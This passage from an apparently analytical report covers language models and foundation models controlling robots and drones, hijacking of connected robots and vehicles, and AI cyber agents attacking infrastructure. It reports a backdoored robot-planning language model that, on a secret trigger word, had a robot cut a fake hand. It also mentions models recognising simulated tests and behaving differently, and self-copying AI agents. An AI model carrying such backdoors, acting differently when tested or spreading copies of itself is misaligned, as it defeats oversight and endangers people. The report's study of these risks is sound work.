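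During testing, a model steered a robot towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot drove off the edge. A language model can correct a misjudged distance in the next sentence of a written answer, but a robot may have fallen or hit someone before the model can correct the mistake.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and broadest comparison, covering several ways of connecting a model to a machine. It found that the robot and the control method affect the score as much as the choice of model does. When models controlled a simulated robot arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

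Language models are too slow to keep a legged robot upright in real time by sending each command themselves. The task takes about 83 commands a second, and a model that answers without extended reasoning produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so it would have to be at least 200 times faster. Speed doesn't explain the low scores, though, because the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each command. A model can also avoid the delay by writing a program that controls the robot. Several models wrote programs that kept a robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds.

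Models did much better when they only gave directions and separate, pretrained software moved the joints. On eleven navigation tasks with a robot dog, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 this way, the highest result. Adding a language model as a supervisor lowered a robot arm's success rate on tasks its own software could already do, although the drop was small with the best supervisors. The strongest models did help with tasks that the software couldn't do alone.

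### Language models and drones

Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, has since built a test called Drone-Bench. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes the results for 15 models from three developers. The job is to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a small drone. Andon Labs divided this into five parts: mapping the office, working out where the drone is, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. Its staff wrote programs for each part with the help of AI, and a model passes if its program works at least as well.

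The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average result was good enough on only three. On a real drone, its program followed the person more closely than the staff's program did. However, the program made such a poor map that it flew the drone at a wall it had identified as a doorway, so it never completed the whole job.

The models wrote programs in advance because they were poor at steering the drone directly. *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, a page on the forum LessWrong by the benchmark's creators, explains that giving one command at a time made the drone too slow to follow anyone.

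Anthropic calls mapping the missing piece and expects that models able to do it will be close to completing the whole job. That may be too optimistic, because all five parts have to work together. If a program had an independent 80 percent chance of success on each part, it would complete all five about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Andon Labs also tested in one office, with slow drones and few people, so success there would be weak evidence that models could do the same job on a crowded street.

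Other tests suggest that models are better at writing drone software than at flying a drone themselves. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), an AI model wrote all the code for a control system that then flew a real drone. Holder, an aerospace engineer, reports in *Drone Bench* that Claude Opus 4.6 could write a flight controller and adapt an existing robot model without help. He hasn't made his benchmark public, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

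Models also have trouble combining what several drones see, which a swarm would need to do. *AirCopBench* tested 40 models on more than 14,600 questions about scenes viewed by several drones. The best model scored about 24 percent below people on average. Answering such questions is a different skill from coordinating drones in flight, and specialized software might do better than a general model.

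The attack drones in Ukraine rely on small recognition programs instead of language models, so these results don't show how well those drones work. Language models could matter more to a group without engineers. Anthropic points out that algorithms already exist for each part of the office task, and that the difficulty lies in choosing, adapting and combining them. If Choussat is right that integration is also the main work left in building a cheap autonomous weapon, models' progress in coding may make such weapons easier to build even while the models remain bad at piloting.

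### Models trained to move robots

Robotics companies increasingly use foundation models, which learn from large and varied datasets before engineers adapt them to particular jobs. One common type, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs movements for the robot. A separate language model may break a longer job into such instructions. Other foundation models learn to predict video of what will happen next and derive movements from it. Others train in simulation with many kinds of robot.

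Broad training is meant to reduce the data a robot needs for each new task. In a test by the Toyota Research Institute, a model with broad training matched or beat models trained for single tasks on nearly every task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, cites this test and rates how well robots could perform 14 tasks. The table below counts those ratings.

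| Stage reached by February 2026 | Navigation tasks | Industrial and household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | 1 | 1 |
| In limited real-world use | 2 | 0 |
| Works in the laboratory | 0 | 3 |
| Works in the laboratory with severe limits | 0 | 5 |
| Only fragments demonstrated | 0 | 2 |

Robots navigate better than they handle objects because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can cross a room while 10 centimetres off course, but missing by that much would stop it from picking up a glass. Attack drones mostly need to navigate, so they can become dangerous long before robots can repair the machines that AI systems depend on.

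A robot's reliability varies greatly with the job. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human help. Another company's robot succeeded with 95 percent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 percent of harder items such as jeans. On a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key, the second company's robots had an average success rate of about 52 percent.

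These differences grow when a job has many steps. Suppose a repair has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete 36 percent of repairs, while one at 99.4 percent would complete 89 percent. Robots that can notice and correct their mistakes would do better.

Unfamiliar objects and places are the other main obstacle. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations used robots trained for one task in one setting, with no evidence that they could work elsewhere. One model, however, folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. But Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding Convergent Robotics, a physical AI safety laboratory, point to benchmarks in which models trained on large and varied robot datasets failed at unseen tasks. A robot that can fold new clothes in a new home may still be unable to do a different task, such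 as unblocking a sink.

Rivière and Denain are independent of the robot makers, but much of their evidence comes from company demonstrations. Direct comparisons of robot models are scarce. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that few public rankings stay up to date, partly because the tests are expensive to run.

One of the 14 tasks, connecting all the cables inside a desktop computer, is directly relevant to whether AI systems could maintain their own hardware. Space is tight and parts are hard to see, and no robot had tried it. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables with 99 percent reliability at human speed. That is impressive if accurate, but the robots work on a production line, while a technician has to deal with faults in many different places.

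Cost also limits the use of robots. According to an index summarised by Anthropic, robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in restricted settings, but they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of them. Cost would matter less to an AI system that had lost its human workers, but until then it limits how many robots companies buy.

It is unclear how much handling people still do in automated laboratories. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements, such as carrying vials between set positions in a pharmaceutical plant, so people have to do any work outside the program. Berman and colleagues think a language model could plausibly control a fixed laboratory arm, because the arm doesn't have to balance. But at the success rates they measured for direct control, people or conventional automation would still have to do almost everything.

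### Whether safety frameworks should cover robots

AI companies' safety frameworks list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks and found that they tend to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified yet. No developer appears to have a separate threshold for operating robots or drones, although this is hard to confirm because companies keep revising their frameworks.

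Anthropic has tested whether Claude can train software to control a robot dog, as part of its tests of whether Claude can do AI research. In November 2025, its policy had a threshold for automating such research. Anthropic wrote that if its models approached that threshold, it would need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware for sudden improvement. Under that approach, robotic skill alone would not trigger new safeguards.

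One argument for a separate threshold is that existing robot standards cover different dangers. Alt and colleagues explain that these standards mainly prevent harmful collisions, and that most robots that must touch things work behind fences or other barriers. The standards don't cover harm without a collision, such as when a robot gently hands a knife to a toddler. Robots are also harder to recall than software, since shutting down a fleet may mean visiting many homes and warehouses.

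A threshold could also make companies decide on safeguards before customers want to remove them. Anthropic expects that once models can reliably match human-AI teams, users will start to see human oversight as a burden. Testing each part of a job separately would give some warning, because a model may master four parts while still failing at the whole job.

The main argument against a threshold is that it might restrict the wrong software. Attack drones can work without language models, and the algorithms for following people are already public. Restricting a general model might do little to stop a skilled attacker while making the model less useful for search and rescue.

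Alt and colleagues argue that physical AI needs separate safety work because robots need many different abilities, which they will acquire over a period in which people can still influence the outcome. Others think such work is unnecessary because sufficiently advanced language models will eventually solve robotics. Alt and colleagues have an interest in their argument, since their laboratory would do this work. However, the tests of direct control support them, because models that could write good software still failed at tasks that required continuous physical control.

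Choosing a reliable test would also be hard. Real-world trials are expensive, and some dangerous situations would be unethical to stage. Simulations are cheaper, but Alt and colleagues worry that models will learn to recognise them and behave differently. The tests could also help developers build more capable robots, although the laboratory hopes to limit this by publishing selectively.

These objections are stronger against a rule that automatically blocks a model's release than against a threshold that triggers further testing. A useful test would measure what a model adds to tools people already have. For example, a company could give novices a harmless drone task and let half of them use the model, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory. If 20 percent succeeded with ordinary software and 60 percent with the model, the company would have evidence that the model helps novices a lot.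 It would need separate tests, closer to Drone-Bench, to find out what the model could do on its own.

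## Taking control of connected robots, vehicles and drones

An attacker who takes over machines that other people have already bought and deployed can skip the materials and delivery steps of the invented six-step attack described earlier. Skipping them would raise the overall chance of success from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200. But the attacker could use only the machines already there. If most were vacuum cleaners, the chance of doing the planned harm might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, which would cut the overall chance to 1 in 1,000.

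### RAND's warning about hijacked robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest case for taking this threat seriously. It is the source of the earlier warning that one software update might someday turn millions of robots hostile. The paper's worst case involves robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run AI as capable as a person at any intellectual task. If many of these robots shared a flaw, an attacker could send them all instructions and leave the AI to work out the details. The attacker might be a government, a criminal or an AI system acting on its own.

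Vermeer and colleagues count self-driving cars and drones as robots, and point out that the world's robots far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff. This is weak evidence of danger, because the comparison counts a warehouse trolley the same as a soldier.

The table below shortens their own table of what different attackers might do.

| Attacker | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
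|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | A continuing campaign | An insurgency using robots | General warfare |
| Organised group | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in writing on global catastrophic risk, since several mass-casualty attacks are enough to meet it. Even an individual could pass the hundred-death threshold with one such attack.

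Groups have a less obvious advantage over individuals when attackers hijack robots than when they have to buy drones. A flaw that lets someone into one robot may let them into thousands with almost no extra effort. A lone attacker would then mainly lack the ability to direct so many machines, which the AI that RAND imagines would provide.

The paper leaves out robots that a state builds itself and sends to war, so it does not apply to the drones in Ukraine. Its most detailed example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The attack would require explosives as well as robots, so the attackers would still have to obtain dangerous materials.

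Vermeer and colleagues expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings. They also think existing security practices could control the risks if companies applied them properly.

### How many machines one flaw exposes

Four quantities give a rough count of the machines an intruder could reach through one flaw:

exposed machines = *N* × *f* × *o* × *u*

Here *N* is the size of the fleet, *f* is the share with the flaw, *o* is the share of flawed machines that are online, and *u* is the share of those online machines that are still unpatched. Suppose a country has a million household robots. If 30 percent have the flaw, half of those are online, and a fifth of the flawed robots online are unpatched, the number exposed is 1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30,000.

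Each share has to describe the machines left after the previous step. If the flaw is mostly in old models that their owners neglect, 60 percent of the machines with the flaw might be unpatched, even if only 20 percent of all robots are. That would leave 90,000 machines exposed.

A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that someone with access to one Shark robot vacuum could reach others, including their cameras and maps of their owners' homes. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that the researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one cloud region in 24 hours. About 674,000, or 45 percent, responded to a harmless probe. But he tested the flaw only on two vacuums he had bought, so it is unclear how many of the 674,000 an intruder could have controlled.

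SharkNinja, the manufacturer, acknowledged his report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when he published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider. The company fixed it a week later on its own cloud system, so owners had nothing to install and *u* dropped to zero almost at once. Manufacturers can use the same central connection that can expose a whole fleet to protect it in a day.

Factory robots often have the opposite combination. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a critical flaw in every older version of the software for one series of Universal Robots' factory arms. The company has released a fix, but each owner has to install it, so *u* may stay high for years. The arms aren't designed to be reachable from the internet, which keeps *o* low for an outsider. There were no known attacks through the flaw when the company disclosed it.

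### Flaws in robots, drones and vehicles

On 2 December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises the group's first analysis. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, attackers could exploit 79 percent over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The group found confirmed fixes for half of the 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90 percent of those in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously threaten people's physical safety.

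These figures suggest that *u* is high for robots, but they count flaws rather than machines, so a flaw in a research robot with ten owners counts as much as one in a robot vacuum with a million. Some makers may also have fixed flaws without telling anyone.

The largest fleets in the public cases are household robots. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to try to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he found DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to live cameras. He told the company and harmed nobody. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI fixed the flaw and promised him $30,000.

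A robot lawnmower is more dangerous because it is heavier and has blades. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris, who was in Germany, steered a Yarbo mower in the United States and nearly ran over an editor from The Verge, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). He also plotted more than 11,000 of the company's machines on a live map, TechRadar reports. The map does not show that he hijacked them all, although Gadget Review's *Why 11,000 Yarbo Robot Lawn Mowers Are A Security Nightmare* claims he did. However, Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) says that access to one device effectively gave access to the whole fleet.

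AI tools can now do some of this research. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) used one to examine three consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton, and reported 38 findings, 16 of which it rated critical. Some findings came only from reading the software and were not confirmed by a working attack, and others were breaches of regulations.

Legged robots have had repeated security problems. In 2025, two researchers found an apparent backdoor, or hidden way in, on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), it allowed anyone to spy on customers around the world. In September that year, researchers disclosed a flaw in two other Unitree robot dogs and two humanoids that could let an attack spread from robot to robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public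 case involving a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, publicly disclosed a similar flaw in the G1 humanoid. He had tested it on only two robots in one room, and Unitree has since largely fixed it.

How far such an attack spreads depends on *R*, the average number of other robots that each hijacked robot goes on to hijack. If *R* is less than 1, a single hijacked robot leads to about 1/(1 − *R*) hijacked robots in total, including itself, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the attack can keep spreading until no robots are left within range. Humanoids are still rare enough that few homes or streets have two within wireless range of each other, so *R* is probably low in most places. It could be much higher in a factory or warehouse with a hundred robots of the same model.

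Military and security forces also use vulnerable machines. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog made by Ghost Robotics. An intruder on the robot's local network could steer it, watch through its cameras or stop the operator from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix. An attacker must first get onto that network, which makes a mass attack difficult but might not protect a single robot at a guarded site.

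Drones from different makers sometimes use the same communication software, so one flaw can affect several brands. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) describes a presentation by the researcher Nick Aleks on flaws in one widely used system. Someone who hacks one drone might be able to reach the rest of its fleet or the control station, because the machines already accept communications from each other. Swarms could be especially exposed for this reason.

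With buses, the worry has been about the manufacturer. Ruter, a Norwegian transport operator, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong in a disused mine, where no outside signals could reach it. Fortune (2025) reports that Yutong had access to the control systems for updates and diagnostics, and that Ruter said it would tighten its security requirements. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* reports that nobody could drive the bus remotely, but its drive system could be shut down remotely, even while it was moving. There was no known case of this on the road.

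Yutong disputes this, saying in electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) that software cannot manipulate steering, braking or acceleration. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* also reports its claim that updates need the operator's approval and do not affect vehicle control. Ruter's finding deserves more weight than a manufacturer's denial because Ruter examined an actual bus, but the finding describes what Yutong could do in theory.

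A manufacturer with this kind of access doesn't need to exploit a flaw, so *f* and *u* drop out of the formula and only the number of connected vehicles matters. heise online's *Investigation* reports that Norway has about 850 Yutong buses and that Britain and Denmark are also looking into the matter. TechSpot reports that the company has exported nearly 110,000 buses to more than 100 countries. If four fifths of them were online with the same kind of access, Yutong could stop about 88,000. That would badly disrupt public transport but probably kill few people directly.

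### Misleading the AI inside a robot

An attacker can also interfere with the AI that plans a robot's actions without breaching the robot's security. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York tampered with a language model that turned spoken requests into steps for a robot. When someone asked for a sliced apple and included a secret trigger word, the robot cut a fake hand instead, according to Head Topics' *Researchers Warn AI Hacked Robots Can Attack Users, Develop Defense*.

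A tampered language model could affect many brands of robot at once, because robotics companies often use models that someone else trained. If ten companies built their robots around the same tampered model, their products would share a flaw even if they had no other software in common. But the attacker would first have to get the tampered model into those products, and then get the trigger to each robot.

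The researchers also built a defence called PROTEA, which uses a second AI system to check each step of a robot's plan for hidden dangers. For example, if a robot has put someone's medicine in a cardboard box, PROTEA would reconsider a later request to throw the box away. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, described it as "reasonably accurate". If it missed 5 percent of harmful plans, about 1,500 of 30,000 hijacked robots would still carry out their harmful plans.

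Alt and colleagues describe real-world trials in which researchers misdirected robots by changing what their cameras saw, in varied light and from different angles. Disconnecting a robot from the internet would not prevent this. However, the attacker must change each robot's surroundings, which is hard to do for thousands of robots in different places.

The case closest to RAND's software update involves Eilik, a pocket-sized companion robot whose AI runs on the maker's servers. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that Azdoufal, the engineer who had found the DJI flaw, could remotely replace the robot's AI model, voice and personality without the owner noticing. Robots from one of the two product lines had connected from about 104,000 household internet addresses. In his tests, Azdoufal made the robot insist that the Earth was flat. An intruder could deceive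 or upset a child this way, but the robot is too small to do much physical harm.

### When a whole fleet stops

Accidental failures give some idea of how many machines can fail at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that police received their first calls at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure; they did not blame an attack.

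A car, unlike a vacuum cleaner, can create danger by stopping. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan froze without pulling over first, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some of them stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. GDN Online reports that the doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police said that nobody was hurt, although Tech Brew (2026) reports some collisions.

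The Baidu outage was the second mass robotaxi failure in less than four months. Tech Brew blames the cars' dependence on central cloud systems. China then suspended new permits for self-driving cars with no person ready to take over, and told local governments to tighten safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

The outage is good evidence that one fault can disable many vehicles at once, but weak evidence that an intruder could drive them into people. A car can stop when its connection fails, but hitting a chosen target requires working controls. The lack of injuries also does not prove that a larger outage would be harmless. If each stopped car had an independent 3 percent chance of causing a death, 100 stopped cars would still have about a 5 percent chance of causing none (0.97¹⁰⁰), while 10,000 would cause 300 deaths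 on average. The true rate is probably far lower, but stopped cars could also kill people indirectly by blocking ambulances.

### From access to coordinated harm

An attacker who controlled 30,000 robots would cause a hundred deaths only if one robot in every 300 killed someone. Robot vacuums could not do that. Robot lawnmowers might injure people who were close by and did not move away, but at any moment most mowers are in sheds or on empty grass. Cars are much more dangerous. If 5 percent of 30,000 exposed cars, or 1,500, were moving when an attack began, one death for every 15 of them would add up to a hundred.

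How much an intruder can control matters as much as the type of machine. If an intruder can only change a self-driving car's destination, the car will still brake for pedestrians. To crash it deliberately, the intruder would need control of the software that steers and brakes. Some flaws in other machines do give that level of control. For example, the one Laflamme found gave him control of the computer that runs the G1's movements.

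Owners can often end an attack themselves by picking up a robot vacuum, shutting a door on a mower or unplugging a charging dock. If hijacked robots run for two hours on a charge and their owners stop charging them, the attack ends within two hours. The continuing robot insurgency that RAND describes would need machines that could find power for themselves, or owners who did not know about the hijacking.

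An off switch helps only if an intruder cannot override it. Gadget Review reports that the emergency stop on a Yarbo mower would not protect its owner, because an intruder could override the safety systems remotely. A switch that physically disconnects the motor from the battery would avoid this problem, but it would not help with a drone in the air or a car on a motorway, where nobody can reach the switch and a sudden loss of power is dangerous.

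The number of robots an intruder can take over also depends on speed. If the intruder had to take them over one by one, at 100 a minute, and the manufacturer cut off access after half an hour, the intruder would control 3,000 of the 30,000 exposed robots. But if one command through the manufacturer's servers reached every robot, the manufacturer might not notice until all 30,000 had received it.

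Varied software limits an attack because attackers usually can't use a flaw in one brand's devices against another's. AI may weaken this limit. In Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*, Giuseppe Serio, an executive at the security company Upstream, argues that AI could adapt malicious software to each new device with much less human work. He cites experiments in which Anthropic observed small AI models copying themselves across devices such as television boxes and ovens. But he says the models were slow, needed a lot of computing power and ran in simplified conditions. He adds that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack in the real world.

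Coordinating thousands of robots would be even harder, because an attacker would have to know where each one was, what surrounded it and what it could do. The cameras and maps that make household robots a threat to privacy would supply some of this information. The tests of AI models described earlier suggest that a language model could plausibly choose destinations and leave the movement to each robot's own software, but would do badly at controlling thousands of robot arms directly.

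For the household robots of 2026, spying is therefore a much more credible danger than mass killing. Self-driving cars could more plausibly cause large-scale harm because they are heavy, fast and already among people. There is no public evidence that an attacker has injured anyone through the flaws described here. That is somewhat reassuring about today's machines, but it is weak evidence about the safety of humanoids that could one day use tools, open doors and recharge themselves.

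### Rules for safer robots

Vermeer and colleagues want designers to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. A floor cleaner doesn't need an arm, and a gardening robot can be slow. Limits built into the hardware still work after a hijacking, because a software update can't make a weak motor strong. But limiting a robot's abilities also makes it less useful. Buyers want humanoids because one machine could do many jobs, and replacing it with ten specialised machines could be expensive.

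This principle can conflict with efforts to keep robots offline. In December 2026 the Japanese company Donut Robotics presented a prototype chip that lets a robot run its AI without a cloud connection, according to Head Topics' *「ヒューマノイドのハッキングはWebよりもシャレにならない」 日本のロボットベンチャーがわざわざ独自チップを作った理由*. An offline robot is harder to reach and does not freeze when the cloud fails. But powerful onboard computing is one of the three features that worry RAND most, because an intruder could run a capable AI on the robot itself.

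RAND also suggests allowing software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop intruders from changing a moving robot's software over the air. Most robots charge often, so they would still receive fixes fairly soon. But if every station gets its files from the same manufacturer, an intruder or hostile government with access to that company's systems could still corrupt the whole fleet, and the restriction would delay the attack by only a few hours.

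Manufacturers could reduce the risk from a malicious update by sending each update to a few robots first. If a manufacturer has a million robots and updates 1 percent of them on the first day, a malicious change would reach 10,000 robots that day instead of a million. However, the other 990,000 would have to wait an extra day for an urgent security fix.

Alt and colleagues point out that a permanent wireless connection to a fleet is a security risk, but that shutting the fleet down takes longer without one. RAND would ban wireless signals except those from authorised controllers, and would require an encrypted channel through which people could take over a malfunctioning or hijacked robot. Anyone who stole access to that channel would gain the control that the ban was meant to prevent. A channel that could only send a robot to a safe place and stop it there would be less useful to a thief.

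Keep-out zones would use transmitters to warn robots away from places such as oil refineries. The zones could prevent many accidents, but a fully hijacked robot might ignore the warning unless separate hardware enforced it. Fake transmitters could also cause trouble, perhaps by stopping traffic as the outage did in Wuhan. RAND also wants malfunctioning robots to follow an order of priorities: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. A robotaxi following these priorities would try to leave the middle lane before it stopped.

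RAND recommends bans for the most dangerous combinations. It would prohibit selling armed robots with highly capable, general AI to civilians. It also suggests governments might ban large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing, and keep all robots out of places such as military command centres. The last rule would have little downside, because it affects few robots and people can do the same work.

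Broader bans would be much more expensive, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that a government could adopt few, if any, without regretting the economic cost. Criminals would ignore a ban, and legitimate companies might design products that satisfied its wording but defeated its purpose. Inspectors would also struggle to check millions of machines. If strict American rules weakened American manufacturers, customers might buy more Chinese robots, which RAND considers a security risk in itself.

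From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require that control systems, including those of robots, do not create dangerous situations when someone maliciously interferes with them, according to Head Topics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*. The rule regulates the result more than the design, so manufacturers can choose among weaker motors, better security and hard-wired stops. Regulators will find compliance difficult to test, because a machine that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one.

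Vermeer and colleagues argue that governments should act while there are still few capable robots and designs are cheap to change. Their argument is strongest for hardware. A manufacturer can improve a robot's software after selling it, but adding a separate stop circuit to a million robots would mean recalling them or sending someone to every owner's home.

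## Harm through networks and hired people, without robots

Some attackers may not need robots. Computers already control the pumps, valves and switches of power grids and waterworks. People can also do the physical work if an AI system or its user pays, persuades or deceives them.

### Weapons made of software

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that military ethicists have paid too much attention to armed machines and too little to autonomous cyber weapons. These weapons are AI agents that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. Dubber and Lazar compare the damage from an armed drone that its army can no longer control to an industrial accident, because the drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Software needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance, and it can copy itself.

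They expect governments to aim these agents at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening civilian lives is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. A small state might also program an agent to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership, as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. Governments racing each other might deploy agents before testing them properly and lose control of one. They use a definition of catastrophe under which the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, falls near the bottom of the scale.

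In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon. They found AI tools that could help with every stage of an attack, but these were least reliable at the last stage, when an agent has to decide on its own what to do inside a network.

Copying makes an agent hard to eliminate. If 1,000 copies are running and defenders have an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, about ten will survive on average, and the chance of catching them all is about 1 in 23,000. Defenders can still win gradually. If they removed 60 percent of the copies every month and each surviving copy then made one more, the 1,000 copies would shrink to about 70 in a year. If they removed only 40 percent a month, the number would grow to about 8,900.

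Large AI models also need powerful computers, which limits where copies can run. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could spread one model across many machines. They concede that slow connections would hamper this approach but expect engineers to solve the problem within a few years.

Their contrast with drones is overstated in two respects. An agent needs electricity, so if it blacked out a region, its own copies there would stop once any backup power ran out. An agent can also run out of ways to attack. As Dubber and Lazar note, a software flaw loses its value to an attacker once it becomes known, because defenders can then fix it. If an agent finds four useful flaws a month and defenders take three months to fix each one, it will have about 12 available at any time. If they take a week, it will have about one.

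Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But rushed fixes can also do damage. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, reports that American officials linked hurried updates to recent outages at Microsoft, in air traffic and on a National Security Agency network.

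Dubber and Lazar argue that AI agents could do a lot of harm unsupervised even if they are error-prone. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. The example is good support for their argument about economic harm, but it is little help in judging whether an agent could kill people on the scale of the tsunami.

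### Attacks on water, power and refrigeration

Hackers have already caused physical effects through computer networks. The table's American cases from before 2026 come from Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article based on official documents. DCOD's *Royaume-Uni : une cyberattaque stoppe une centrale 4 jours* (2026) describes the British generator and the later American water attacks. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* describes the French case.

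| Place and date | Physical effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | Hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station | Station serving two townships; staff ran it by hand |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A water tank overflowed | One tank, for 30 to 45 minutes |
| Britain, reported August 2026 | A power generator stopped | One small generator, for four days |
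| United States, from 26 July 2026 | Flooding, low water pressure and notices to boil water | More than 30 water facilities |
| France, 11–12 October 2026 | Supermarket refrigerators heated up to 50°C, spoiling food and reportedly starting fires | Hundreds of shops |

None of these reports mentions a death. They disagree about where the American water attacks took place. DCOD reports attacks in 12 states, while TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* places 30 affected systems in Minnesota. Hammer writes that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or sent contaminated water to an American tap. In Ukraine, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and working the switches by hand.

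Manual operation limits the damage only if enough trained people are available. Hammer says remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. If hackers disabled the controls at 300 such plants, the operators might need 1,200 extra workers at once. The staff at Aliquippa had to take over only one station. US rules require gas pipeline companies to rehearse manual operation, but Hammer reports that over 70 percent of the water systems inspected in the months before May 2024 were breaking basic security rules.

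The length of a disruption also depends on whether attackers destroy equipment or only switch it off. Staff can restart a pump that was switched off, but a burnt-out motor has to be replaced. An attacker who destroys equipment faster than crews can replace it could keep services down for months, as with repeated drone strikes on substations. Known cyberattacks have done far less damage than this.

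AI's role in these attacks is often unclear. Investigators have not confirmed that AI was used in the French case. According to TechRadar, American agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI-generated programs against industrial controllers, so they needed far less expertise. In an earlier campaign against Mexican government bodies, hackers used Claude and GPT models to explore the computers of a water utility near Monterrey. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the security company Dragos found that AI sped up known methods but that the hackers never reached the utility's control systems.

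The NCSC recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. It said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses but did so faster, more persistently and at lower cost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The security company Orange Cyberdefense identified about 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 7,100 in all of 2025. None of those it analysed was run entirely by AI, Adevărul reports. For now, AI seems to help human attackers attempt more intrusions.

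### Britain's tests of AI hackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its results changed very quickly in 2026.

| Range | What it simulates | April | May | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | – |
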